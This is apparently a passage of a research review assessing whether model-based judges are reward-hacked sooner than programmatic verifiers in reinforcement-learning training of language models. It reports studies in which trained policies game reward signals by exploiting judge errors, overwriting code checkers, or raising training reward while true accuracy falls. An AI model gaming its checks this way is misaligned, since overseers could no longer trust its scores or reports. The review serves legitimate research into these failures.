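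Higher accuracy after training doesn't prove that a verifier's reward was sound. Ruling out other explanations for the gain requires a control run with random rewards or a benchmark newer than the model. This matters for the judges that succeeded in Huang and colleagues' study, because the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, could complete 21.2% of truncated MATH-500 problems word for word, and MATH-500 was one of the study's six benchmarks. All the runs started from the same policy, so the differences between verifiers are more informative than the gains themselves. The study's evidence of hacking is more reliable, because memorization might raise a benchmark score but wouldn't make the training reward rise while the gold score falls.

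### Whether the structure of errors matters more than their rate

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate, because errors that the policy can learn to trigger do more harm than random ones. They also concluded that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a model. If they are right, a verifier's softness matters only to the extent that it makes exploitable errors more common.

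The finding is partly true by definition, because in most studies the only evidence that an error was exploitable is that the policy exploited it. Lyu and colleagues avoid this circularity because they measured exposure before training and then correctly predicted which exploit would come first. But exposure includes the false positive rate for the particular pattern, so that rate still matters, even though the overall error rate on ordinary answers predicts little.

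Even the overall error rate can decide the outcome when it is extreme. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. They also cite a case in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of its rewards at random, although theory predicts only slower learning at that rate ($J = 0.4$). Qwen2.5-7B withstood flips on 40% of questions, scoring 72.0% on MATH-500 compared with 75.9% without flips.

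The survey's table of training outcomes also gives some support to the common belief about judges. Excluding studies in which researchers injected errors, the table lists five studies with model verifiers, and all five report a plateau, divergence or collapse. Three of the six studies with program verifiers also report one of these outcomes, and in two of those three the policy could overwrite the checker. If the type of verifier made no difference, and researchers had chosen what to study and publish without regard to the result, a split at least this lopsided would still occur about one time in eight. Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of effects because the studies differ too much to compare their size.

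### How well each version of the claim holds up

No version of the claim that judges fail sooner has strong support, because none is backed by several independent studies that each have a programmatic control, repeated runs and a trustworthy gold score.

| Version of the claim | Studies with a programmatic control | Main weakness | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small generative judges with a reference answer are exploited sooner than answer checkers | Huang and colleagues: one of three such judges, on three datasets | One run per setting | Moderate for some judges |
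| Judges without a reference answer inflate scores more than exact match does | Zhou; *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* | Mostly small models and grade-school problems | Moderate |
| Judges that replace unit tests are exploited sooner than the tests | Plesner and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues; Shum and colleagues | Mixed results; hacking hard to separate from a poor signal | Weak |
| Rubric judges are exploited sooner than programs | None | Only comparisons between judges | Untested |
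| All soft verifiers are exploited sooner than all programs | Huang and colleagues; Arunkumar and colleagues | Few runs with the judges that held up | Contradicted |

The first claim has less independent support than the number of papers suggests. Lyu and colleagues confirmed that the judge that failed is easy to exploit, but they retested it with exploits that Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues had already published, and they didn't test an answer checker for comparison. The two studies behind the second claim used different training methods, which makes their agreement more convincing, but they used the same dataset.

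A few exceptions are enough to refute the claim that every model judge fails sooner than every program. Arunkumar and colleagues' policies, for example, exploited two hand-written programs but not the model judge. Most model judges could still fail sooner than most programs. Testing that would require a representative sample of the judges and programs that developers use, and researchers have mostly studied verifiers that were cheap to run or already known to have flaws.
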